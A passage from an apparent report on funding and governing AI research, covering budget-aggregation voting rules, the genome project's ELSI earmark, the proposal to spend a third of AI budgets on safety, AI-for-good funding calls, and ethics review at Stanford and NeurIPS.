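and the median stays the same, because 60 and 100 are both above it. Reporting 0 instead of 20 for the other areas makes no difference either, since both numbers are below the median.

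Lying can change the result in other cases, but Freeman and colleagues proved that it never reduces the total gap between the liar's ideal percentages and the actual ones, added up across all the areas. If the phantoms stay still, a false report can only leave an area's median where it is or push it away from the liar's ideal. The phantoms then move until the medians add up to 100 again. That movement may help the liar, but never by more than the false report hurt them.

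The cost is that the rule sometimes overlooks a division that would be better for somebody and no worse for anybody. In one of Freeman and colleagues' examples, the rule gives three areas 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Compare this with a division of 40-50-10:

| Voter's ideal | Total gap with 40-40-20 | Total gap with 40-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0-50-50 | 80 points | 80 points |
| 50-50-0 | 40 points | 20 points |
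| 90-0-10 | 100 points | 100 points |

The change would halve one voter's gap and leave the other two the same.

The guarantee also depends on how voters judge the result. If the voter who wants 50-50-0 reported 100-0-0, the rule would give 50-25-25. That voter's total gap would grow from 40 to 50 points, but the first area would get 50 per cent instead of 40. A voter who cared only about the first area would therefore still gain by exaggerating. Many research lobbies care only about their own area, so a funder should expect the rule to discourage exaggeration more among the general public than among professors defending their own field.

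### Proportional shares

Another rule that discourages lying chooses the division with the smallest total gap across all voters. But if 100 people want to spend everything on safety and 99 want to spend everything on health, it gives safety the whole budget. In such cases, the rule with evenly spaced phantoms splits the money in proportion to the number of supporters, so safety gets 100/199 and health gets 99/199.

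This protects a minority whose members all want the same single thing. When opinions are more mixed, the rule's result can be far from the average. If half the voters want a 100-0 split between two projects and the other half want 50-50, the average is 75-25, but the rule gives 50-50. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) proves that with two projects, no rule under which voters do best by reporting their true preferences can guarantee a result closer to the average than this.

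More sophisticated rules have not removed the limit. Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2023), in *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation*, placed the phantoms so that each project's funding stays as close to the average as rules of this type allow. de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found truthful rules of a different type, but proved that the known limits on fairness also apply to these rules if they treat all voters alike and all projects alike, and if their outcomes don't jump when a voter slightly changes a report. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) shows that no truthful rule that treats all projects alike can satisfy a stronger kind of proportionality, in which, broadly, each voter's share of the money goes only to things that voter supports.

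A funder might do better to tolerate a little lying. When voters tick the areas they approve of, no rule can be fair, efficient and proof against lying, even if "fair" means very little. But *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) shows that the Nash rule, which maximises the product of all the voters' benefits, is fair and efficient, and that a voter can at most double their own benefit by lying. That is still a large gain, but the voter would need to know a lot about everyone else's votes to achieve it.

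Proportional shares also have practical problems that better mathematics won't solve. A two per cent share of a $50 million budget is $1 million, which could pay for a trial of the clinic model but not for training a large model from scratch. One group's share might pay for better face recognition while another's pays for ways to defeat it. Shares based on group size also do little for people with a rare disease, who need more research per person than everyone else. A proportional rule therefore works better for dividing money among broad areas than for choosing projects.

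### Vetoes for minorities

A group that would suffer serious harm from a project may want to stop it, and a share of the budget does little to help it do so. A veto would protect the group, but giving many groups a veto can block most projects. If each of ten groups has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a project, only 35 per cent of projects survive, and with twenty groups only 12 per cent do.

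Vetoes also appear when people try to escape Arrow's theorem by loosening the ordering condition slightly, so that a group may be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, and still prefer A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions hold, a fixed set of people then decides for the group whenever they all agree, and any one of them who prefers A to B can prevent the group from preferring B to A.

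Another difficulty, which Baum discusses, is that people refuse to trade some values for anything. One group may think that nobody should ever use patient records without consent, and another that no patient should ever die because of a consent form. If the first group can veto a project and the second can veto its cancellation, the funder can neither go ahead with the project nor cancel it.

Narrow vetoes avoid most of this. For example, the speakers of a small language could have the right to refuse the use of their recordings, but not to stop research on speech in general. The funder would still have to decide who represents them.

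### Discussion before voting

Discussion can help even if it doesn't produce agreement. Suppose the three groups discuss their rankings and come to see the areas as lying on a scale, with efficiency at one end, safety at the other and health in the middle. The efficiency group still likes efficiency best, but now ranks health above safety. Health then beats both safety and efficiency by two groups to one. This removes the cycle, although each group still has a different favourite.

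The political scientists Christian List and John Dryzek argued that deliberation can bring some order to people's preferences in this way, and List and colleagues reported in 2013 that it sometimes does. But people may also leave a discussion with more considerations in mind than they brought, and a single scale may then fit their opinions worse than before. Whoever introduces the topic can also influence which scale people adopt. If the organiser had described the choice as between quick and slow results, a different area might have ended up in the middle.

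Baum also doubts that group discussion reliably improves people's values, since groups can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members. Someone with enough money could also try to change opinions before the discussion starts. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people might deliberately change a society's values to influence AI systems that follow them. According to a summary by GCRI, the research institute where Baum works, they could even change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or genocide. A company that wanted public money for its own kind of research would more likely start with advertising. No voting rule can correct for such persuasion, because the people persuaded report their opinions honestly.

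### Separate funders with separate values

A society can let several funders follow different values instead of combining everyone's. Halpern and colleagues describe similar proposals in AI research to train several language models for groups with different values, rather than one model for an average person who may not exist.

Having separate funders helps research mainly because an unusual project needs only one sympathetic funder. A health foundation could support the clinic model even if most voters preferred safety research, and nobody would have to resolve a voting cycle. But because of the unilateralist's curse, separate funders work best alongside common rules about serious harm.

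The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports AI safety work, combines values within one organisation. In each round, its funders agree on four to twelve recommenders, who read the applications. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the survival and flourishing fund grant applications open* describes one round. Each recommender estimated the value of giving each applicant additional money, then changed the estimates after discussion with the others. The funders decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final grants.

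This lets recommenders show how strongly they feel as well as how they rank applicants. A recommender can indicate that an applicant's first $100,000 would be extremely valuable and the next $100,000 hardly worth giving. But little protects recommenders from one another's exaggeration except the judgement of the funders, who make the final decisions. The process combines the opinions of a few people the donors trust, which is reasonable for private money but would be hard to defend for a public agency.

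For 2026 the fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Each has its own recommenders and $2 million to $4 million, according to the grants website Granted AI. The recommenders for animal welfare don't have to persuade anyone that animals matter more than the climate, but someone still had to decide which subjects got their own rounds and how much money to put in each.

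## Funding rules

After deciding how much to spend on a subject, a funder still has to get researchers to work on it. It can reserve a share of its budget, attach conditions to grants, choose the wording of its calls for proposals, or pay for completed results. Researchers can formally comply with any of these rules while changing little about their work.

An *earmark* is a fixed share of a research budget that a funder reserves for a stated purpose. It mainly affects who enters a field. If a health funder sets aside 5 per cent of its budget every year for research on how nurses use AI, a young sociologist can build a career on the subject. But a department can claim the money by renaming a project it already runs.

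A *grant condition* is something a team must do to receive or keep its money. The clinic model's funder might require a nurse on the core team, or ethics committee approval before it releases the grant. A team that doesn't want a nurse's advice can still meet the first condition by naming one who comes to a single meeting.

The wording of a call for proposals affects what people propose. If a funder asks for "innovative uses of AI in rural health", researchers are unlikely to apply for money to print a one-page checklist. But applicants can reword a proposal without changing the project. US federal funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, note that people who had called themselves materials scientists or organic chemists became nanotechnologists,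 and suggest that the search for funding may partly explain the change.

A *prize* lets entrants choose their method but makes them bear the financial risk. Suppose a funder offers $2 million for the program that best matches expert nurses' decisions on 1,000 recorded cases, and an entry costs $500,000 to prepare. A team with a 20 per cent chance of winning would receive $400,000 on average, less than it spends, so it will enter only if it has other funding or another reason to take part. The winning program may also do well on the recorded cases but badly with real patients.

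With a *purchase commitment*, a funder promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. It might offer $20 for each of the first 500,000 consultations in which a nurse uses a suitable model. A company would then know that it could earn up to $10 million, and the funder would pay nothing if nobody built the model. However, the company could collect the money by persuading clinics to use the model for every patient, including those whose problems are too minor to need it.

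### The genome project's reserved share

The main precedent for an ethics earmark comes from the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, who directed the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in October 1988 that part of the project's budget would pay for research on its effects on society. Given the history of eugenics, people had good reason to fear that employers and insurers would discriminate against carriers of genetic disorders. The resulting field is called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

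*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the earmark developed. The NIH genome centre first set aside 3 per cent of its budget and raised this to 5 per cent in 1991. The Energy Department, its partner in the project, spent 3 per cent after Senator Al Gore criticised it for reserving nothing. In 1993 Congress required the NIH centre to spend at least 5 per cent. The centre later became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), and the rule still applies to the money it gives to outside researchers.

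NHGRI spent $1.57 million on ELSI research in 1990. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) lists $23.53 million for fiscal 2023. ELSI's share of the genomics budget stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent from 2018 to 2021. The legal minimum has therefore worked almost like a maximum, since ethics funding grew with the genomics budget but its share hardly rose.

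The funding created a field of research. According to Dolan and colleagues, there had been almost no literature to help people think about the social effects of a new technology, and ELSI scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books. They also credit this research with influencing the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and contributing evidence to the Supreme Court case that overturned the common practice of patenting genes. Other results include better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. Dolan works at a centre that NHGRI has funded, and laws have many causes, so the paper may give the research a little too much credit. But even a modest contribution to a national law against genetic discrimination is a good return on about $20 million a year.

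Critics complain that the programme studied genomics without altering its course. Watson may have intended this. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group, reported that he said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* also quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked."

Andrews resigned in 1996 after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. After an outside review recommended restructuring the group, its remaining members resigned too. The advisory groups that replaced it mostly reviewed the ELSI grants and suggested priorities for them.

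The criticism is largely fair if "course" means the choice of scientific questions. The consent forms and data rules changed how geneticists worked, and the laws changed what others could do with the results, but none of them changed what the project set out to sequence. More money might not have helped. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, thought a split of 95 to 5 absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" An equal split would have paid for far more ethics research without giving the ethicists any say over the other half.

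Congress tried a different approach with nanotechnology. A 2003 law required agencies to integrate research on societal concerns with the technical research "insofar as possible", and named AI that exceeds human capacity as one of the concerns. Fisher and Mahajan thought this could give ethics research more influence than it had in the genome project. But the law also called for faster commercial use of nanotechnology, and did not establish who would consider the concerns or with what authority. A House committee also defeated an amendment to reserve at least 5 per cent of the funding for research on societal concerns, or $185 million of the $3.7 billion the law authorised.

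The genome earmark has lasted. In NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), staff proposed renewing the main funding calls with only minor changes. But according to NHGRI's *GSWG Council Update* (2026), its advisers thought it essential to tell researchers that ELSI work is still valued and funded. They also wanted clearer guidance on how research on health disparities fits the administration's priorities. The earmark protects total ELSI funding, but researchers may still be unsure whether their own topics are welcome.

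### The proposal to spend a third on safety

The best-known proposal for an AI earmark is much larger. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton are among the founders of modern machine learning. *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024.

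Their list of eligible work includes research on making models honest and reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding how they work internally, and reducing bias. It also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, methods of assessing risk to society, and defences against misuse of AI.

Bengio and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve these problems by themselves, and cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. This is a strong argument for spending more on safety, but it doesn't show that the right share is a third rather than a fifth or a half. They described a third as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, which suggests they wanted rough parity between the two.

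Bengio and colleagues also suggested that governments offer prizes and purchase commitments. These would suit a narrow product, such as a program that detects forged videos, better than a "safe" general model. As the researchers themselves point out, tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so the buyer would not know whether the model was safe.

A company that wanted to meet the target would have to take the resources from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In his starting case, safety gets 5 of every 100 units, or about 9 per cent of the research total. The laboratory could raise this to a third in two ways:

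| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Capability research pays | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 |
| Customers pay | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Taking computing power from capability research slows that research. In his main scenario, Gan assumes that its speed depends on the square root of its computing power, so a cut from 50 to 36.7 would reduce the speed by about 14 per cent. If the computing power is taken from customers instead, capabilities arrive on time but customers lose almost half their service.

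Gan finds that who should fund safety work depends partly on what happens to the chips when capability research ends. If they can then serve customers, delay loses a lot, and customers should fund the work. If they can't, capability research should help fund it too. He also finds that customer-funded safety spending should come early, because the knowledge it produces reduces every later risk. In a scenario that assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, early safety work cuts the chance to 51 per cent. These percentages follow from assumptions about risk and are not forecasts.

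One of Gan's results supports earmarking a fixed share of funding for safety research. In the cases he tested, a regulator lost little by committing to a fixed share before it knew how well the research would work. The exception was safety research that also made AI more capable, as work on following instructions can.

### What companies and governments spend

No published figures show that a major AI developer has met the one-third target. The most useful figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company would have to multiply that share by more than five to reach a third.

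But the target is a share of the budget, and computing power is only part of the budget. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic notes safety research often needs much less computing power than training a leading model. A researcher who spends a year studying a small model needs a full salary but few chips. The 6 per cent figure therefore probably understates safety's share of total spending, and it covers only one week.

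Other measures have their own problems. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But counting titles gives a short post the same weight as a two-year project, and safety's share may fall only because a company has started to publish more about its products.

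In 2023, as Gan notes, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. This was less than a third, and the amount would not grow with the company's computing power. If that power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring needed about 20 per cent more computing. Monitoring is a running cost, not research. A company that added 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of research and counted the monitoring as safety spending could report a safety share of 17 per cent, halfway to the target, without funding any new studies.

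Governments seldom list safety separately in their totals for AI research. A third of NSF's $700 million a year for AI would be about $233 million.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends £15 million, the size of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment programme, in less than five hours. But if a researcher costs £150,000 a year, £15 million would pay for 100 researchers for a year. Public programmes can therefore do more for research that needs people than for research that needs large models.

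Among philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on its recommenders' estimates to choose projects. Funders of public-interest AI more often publish criteria in advance, such as the share of funding that must stay in poorer countries.

### When a funder renames old work

Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on AI research, including $20 million on safety, and a new rule requires it to spend 30 per cent on safety. If its budget stays the same and it does no more than the rule requires, the earmark adds $10 million at most. The funder can reduce this by renaming research that it already supports:

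| Existing work renamed as safety | New safety research | Safety spending in the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $30 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| $10 million | $0 | $30 million |

The annual report looks the same in every case.

Renaming can be honest. Before the rule, nobody had a reason to look for safety research among the other grants, and a project on making image recognition work in fog may deserve the safety label. Bengio and colleagues would count such work. Funders also change their own vocabulary. The European Union introduced its version of ELSI in 1994 as ELSA, and *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) describes how its funders later moved to "responsible research and innovation". A scholar of genetic testing might have had to describe the same work in new terms to remain eligible.

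The funder can prevent much of this by applying the new definition to last year's grants before it sets the percentage. If safety research already gets $30 million, the funder needs a 40 per cent earmark to add $10 million. It could also publish a list of the projects it counts, so that outsiders can object to the doubtful ones.

An earmark for safety research doesn't guarantee more of it, even if the funded work is labeled accurately. If a university had already planned to hire two safety researchers with its own money, it can pay them from the earmark and spend the savings on something else. To detect this, the funder would have to ask what the university had planned to do without the grant, and the university would have a strong incentive to say it hadn't planned to hire anyone.

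The problem is harder inside companies, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capabilities. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether chips are training or running a model, but that it's much harder to tell the purpose of the research. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every computing job with details such as the user, the model and the data, then disclose how much computing went to capability research.

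They think that companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that better auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large change, such as the fall in their example from 66 to 20 per cent of computing spent on capability research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

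### Calls for "AI for social good"

The text of a funding call determines much of what researchers do with the money earmarked for a subject. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35 documents in which funders described programmes that use AI for purposes such as public health and climate action. The programmes dated from 2017 to 2025 and were worth about $410 million in total.

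The researchers searched Google as an applicant might, found 296 links, and followed references to further programmes. They kept 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders, including governments, foundations, nonprofits and technology companies. One researcher labelled the themes in every document, and a colleague checked each set of labels. They did not use a fixed list of themes or measure how often readers agreed, because they treated the analysis as interpretive. The sample includes only English-language documents and isn't statistically representative, so it is better evidence of what kinds of calls exist than of how common each kind is.

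Lin and colleagues placed the documents on a range from technology-centred to balanced. A technology-centred funder starts with what AI can do, while a balanced one gives equal attention to the problem and the people who have it. Many documents had features of both. These examples come from different parts of the range:

| | More technology-centred | More balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | UNICEF wanted data science or AI that could "benefit humanity" | Wellcome wanted research on anxiety and depression in young people |
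| Selection criteria | Google judged impact, use of AI, feasibility and scalability | Lacuna Fund also judged whether local people would maintain and use the data |
| Applicants | UNICEF wanted for-profit start-ups with a working prototype | Wellcome's African prize required people with experience of mental health problems on the team |
| Support | Microsoft offered time on its own cloud service | Wellcome held events where applicants could find partners |

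Some balanced funding calls also remove the incentive for novelty, one of the values that machine learning authors stress most. The organisation Climate Change AI, for example, told applicants that they could use an existing method if it suited the problem.

Most funders that mentioned affected communities expected teams to consult them, often late in the project, rather than give them control. The median grant lasted a year and a half, and funders seldom offered money to maintain a system after launch. Many provided technical training, but none explicitly offered training in working with communities.

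A funder can ask for community involvement and still give it little weight. Wellcome's African prize gave it 10 per cent of the score. Under that weighting, a team that scores nothing for involvement and 90 per cent on everything else beats a team with full marks for involvement and 75 per cent on the rest, by 81 points to 77.5. Wellcome guarded against this by also requiring entrants to involve people with relevant experience. A funder without such a condition could set a minimum score for involvement.

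Wellcome also changed the prize's design after the first round, for the UK and South Africa, attracted fewer South African applicants than it expected. For the next round, it gave a research centre in Africa the leading role in choosing themes and selecting applications. The partners allowed more time for projects and put someone with experience of mental health problems on the selection panel.

Lin and colleagues recommend that other funders also involve communities before writing a call for proposals. They want funders to choose narrower problems, let communities help define success, and pay community members directly as joint leaders of projects. They also want grants to cover maintenance after launch and the months or years it takes to build trust.

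Lin and colleagues base their recommendations mainly on earlier studies, in which technology projects lasted longer when communities took part throughout. They did not trace what the 35 programmes achieved, so they cannot show that the balanced calls produced better projects. Following their advice could also mean funding fewer projects, because a funder that doubles the length of its grants and keeps the same annual budget for each can afford only half as many. Longer grants are probably worthwhile for a tool that nurses will depend on for years, but less so for a quick test of whether the tool works.

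Applicants could satisfy some of the new rules in form only. Lin and colleagues suggest that funders ask for letters from communities when evaluating projects. A team could write such a letter itself and ask a busy clinic manager to sign it. The funder would learn more by calling the manager, or by paying the clinic directly and letting it choose the team.

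## Ethics review of proposals and papers

A project can meet all of a funder's rules and still put people at risk. Many institutions therefore ask a committee to look for ethical problems, either before the research starts or when researchers submit it for publication. The committee can change a project and occasionally stop it, but it rarely helps decide what to fund instead.

### Why most AI research escapes institutional review boards

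In the United States, the usual committee is an institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research for risks to the people it studies. IRBs grew out of medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. In response, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal agencies turned these into regulations called the Common Rule.

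Under the government regulations in *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017), an IRB can approve, require changes to or forbid any study it covers, and university officials cannot overrule a refusal. The board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution.

But the rule applies only to studies that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, and only if they involve human subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher gathers information, either by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. The clinic team's trial would involve human subjects, because nurses and patients would take part. A team that trained a language model on public web pages would probably not need a full review, because the rule exempts research on existing, publicly available information,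 even if it identifies people. The rule would not cover a team that proved a theorem about learning algorithms, because that work has no human subjects.

Even in the clinic trial, the IRB would consider only some of the possible harms. It would ask how many seriously ill patients the model might send home during the study. But under the rule, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If its members expected clinics to dismiss nurses once the model was ready, they would have to leave that out of their decision. They could still count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, although that importance also depends on how people later use it.

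There is a good reason for the limit. The rule's example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, and a board that could block studies for such effects might block one because its members disliked the policy. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, proposes a smaller change in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, which recommends that IRBs also try to reduce research risks to living people who are not subjects. This could protect a pedestrian who walks past a trial of a delivery robot, but not a nurse who loses her job five years after a study ends.

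### Stanford's review, step by step

Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to consider harms that IRBs leave out. The idea began with a rejected grant application. In *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, from Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email from Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, who remarked that IRBs focused on risks to human subjects, not to human society. Bernstein realised that AI projects that never need an IRB's approval still need money. He worked with the political scientist Margaret Levi, and Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed a review. The ESR therefore relies on control of funding, as earmarks and grant conditions do.

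Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process:

1. Applicants attach a statement of at least one page to their proposal. They describe its risks to society as a whole, to groups within society and to the rest of the world. They then state what researchers in their field should do about such risks, and how their own design does it.
2. The funder carries out its usual merit review and passes on the proposals it wants to support.
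3. At least two professors on the ESR panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They write comments for the applicants and privately rate their level of concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It decides which projects can go ahead at once and which applicants must reply to its comments.
5. The panel's chairs discuss the replies with the applicants, by email or in person, until they have a plan that the panel can support.
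6. The panel sends its recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

The first version of the form had no question on how applicants would address the risks, and many used the space to argue that the risks were unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues therefore added the second half of the statement.

In one large proposal, six professors planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers and whether the data would represent different kinds of students. It also warned that a system trained to minimize dropouts might concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. In response, the team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity throughout the project.

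The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a team developing sensors that detect stress at work. The applicants knew that oppressive employers could use the sensors for surveillance, but they offered little beyond saying they took privacy seriously. After a meeting, their reply was mostly about protecting data during the study. They finally promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy features of their design and why these mattered. An employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore that explanation, so the promise probably does more to influence other researchers than to protect workers.

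### The first year's results

In its first year the ESR reviewed six proposals for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which pay for early work on an idea. The panel required replies from all six large-grant applicants and ten of the seed-grant applicants. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Panellists identified risks that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 seed proposals. The table shows the number of seed proposals in which applicants and panellists each raised the most common issues.

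| Issue | Raised by applicants | Added by panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse of the technology | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The issue the panel most often added was harm to particular groups, which applicants mentioned less than any other issue in the table. Many applicants also wrote about the safety or privacy of their research participants, although the form was supposed to cover risks to everyone else.

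Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed projects' lead researchers and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said that the ESR had influenced the design of their research. The published percentages fit 15 people out of 26, so a few projects probably sent more than one answer. The later journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the 58 per cent figure. If one person from each of the 12 projects that did not respond had reported no influence, the figure would have been 39 per cent (15 out of 38).

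The word "influenced" could cover anything from an extra paragraph to a new project. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name something specific they had changed. One of the four had made privacy the main research question in a project on buildings and well-being. Six others expected the review to affect their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher said the panel's advice might have helped, but the team had already collected its data.

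These answers are good evidence that researchers can tolerate the process. All the respondents said they would submit to it again, though 37 per cent of those whose proposals passed immediately would do so only if required. The responses surprised Bernstein, who had expected complaints about bureaucracy.

They are much weaker evidence that the ESR improved research. As Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge, nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because it included the review. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many would have made the same changes after talking to a sceptical colleague. A funder could test this by sending a random half of its selected proposals through the review. It could then ask experts who did not know which proposals had been reviewed to compare the final research plans.

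### Toxic chemicals

By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to a letter to NSF from Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, greater inequality in 60 per cent and loss of privacy in 45 per cent.

The 80 per cent is the share of projects in which somebody raised bias as a risk, not the share that produced a biased system. The form may also have pushed the figures up, because from the second year its instructions listed the issues panellists had raised most often, which makes applicants more likely to mention them.

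The letter also describes a project to build a program that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. A drug company could use it to discard dangerous compounds early, but a poisoner could use it to find them. The applicants noticed this risk while working through an example in the ESR form. They promised to publicise the program's proper uses and set up a way to monitor its use.

The panel thought the tool needed stronger protection because it was attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the ESR for more advice, and the ESR began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

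This is the letter's strongest example in favor of the ESR. Filling in the form led the applicants to discover a serious danger, and the panel persuaded them to pursue the issue further. An IRB would probably never have considered it, because chemicals are not human subjects. However, Stanford HAI did not report whether the final program was any harder to misuse, or whether anyone suggested not building it.

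The panel sees only the proposals that the funder has already picked, so it could not have suggested spending the money on antidotes instead. Its review can make a chosen project safer but has little effect on which project the funder chooses. NSF applicants already have to describe how their work could benefit society. Stanford HAI's letter recommends that they also describe how it could cause harm, and that merit reviewers judge both. A serious danger could then count against a proposal while reviewers were still comparing it with others.

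Of the 16 people interviewed about the Ethics and Society Review, 11 agreed to some extent that it should be able to reject an especially unethical proposal. But one engineer worried that grant decisions would become a weighted score of scientific merit and social good, which is close to what people who want human values to direct research are asking for.

### From impact statements to a checklist

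Conferences review research after the work is done. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society, and tried out a separate ethics review. The following year it replaced the required statement with a checklist. Authors now answer questions on subjects ranging from whether others can reproduce their results to whether the work might cause harm. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still expects authors to consider negative effects but lets them decide where to discuss them. Unless the discussion is in an appendix, it counts toward the nine-page limit for the main text.

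*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by the organisers Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), reports that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers for specialists in ethics to read. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and all of them did. It rejected one paper because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

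Whether a paper had an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment, the conference gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, or 7 per cent of those flagged by at least one.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed. When two of them read the same flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35 per cent of cases, and they disagreed in about 26 per cent. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. A late keyword search also found unflagged papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

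These problems make later flag rates hard to interpret. NeurIPS (2023) published the following figures:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers flagged | 4.37% (474 of 10,858) | 3.77% (502 of 13,321) |
| Main track | 3.48% | 3.20% |
| Datasets and benchmarks track | 25.06% | 10.96% |

The organisers interpreted the fall in the rate of flagged papers as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be true of dataset creators, whose papers account for most of the fall. In the main track, a change to the review form could explain it. From 2023 reviewers had to name at least one specific concern, but in 2022 they had named none for 80 of the 362 flagged papers. Without those 80, the 2022 rate would have been 2.7 per cent, lower than the 2023 rate. Any of these rates could also have changed because reviewers became more or less watchful.

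### What ethics reviewers can do in 2026

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS advise on papers but cannot reject them. They comment on the risks and recommend changes, and the authors can respond. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the ordinary reviews as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting papers. But in extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, no matter how good the science is.

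Ordinary reviewers, who may specialise in a field such as optimisation, have more influence than ethicists over whether a paper is rejected on ethical grounds, because ethics is part of the scoring scale. A paper should have no unaddressed ethical considerations if it is to receive either of the two highest scores, and such considerations can justify the lowest score. However, the handbook advises reviewers not to lower a paper's score over an ethical concern until the ethicists have looked at it.

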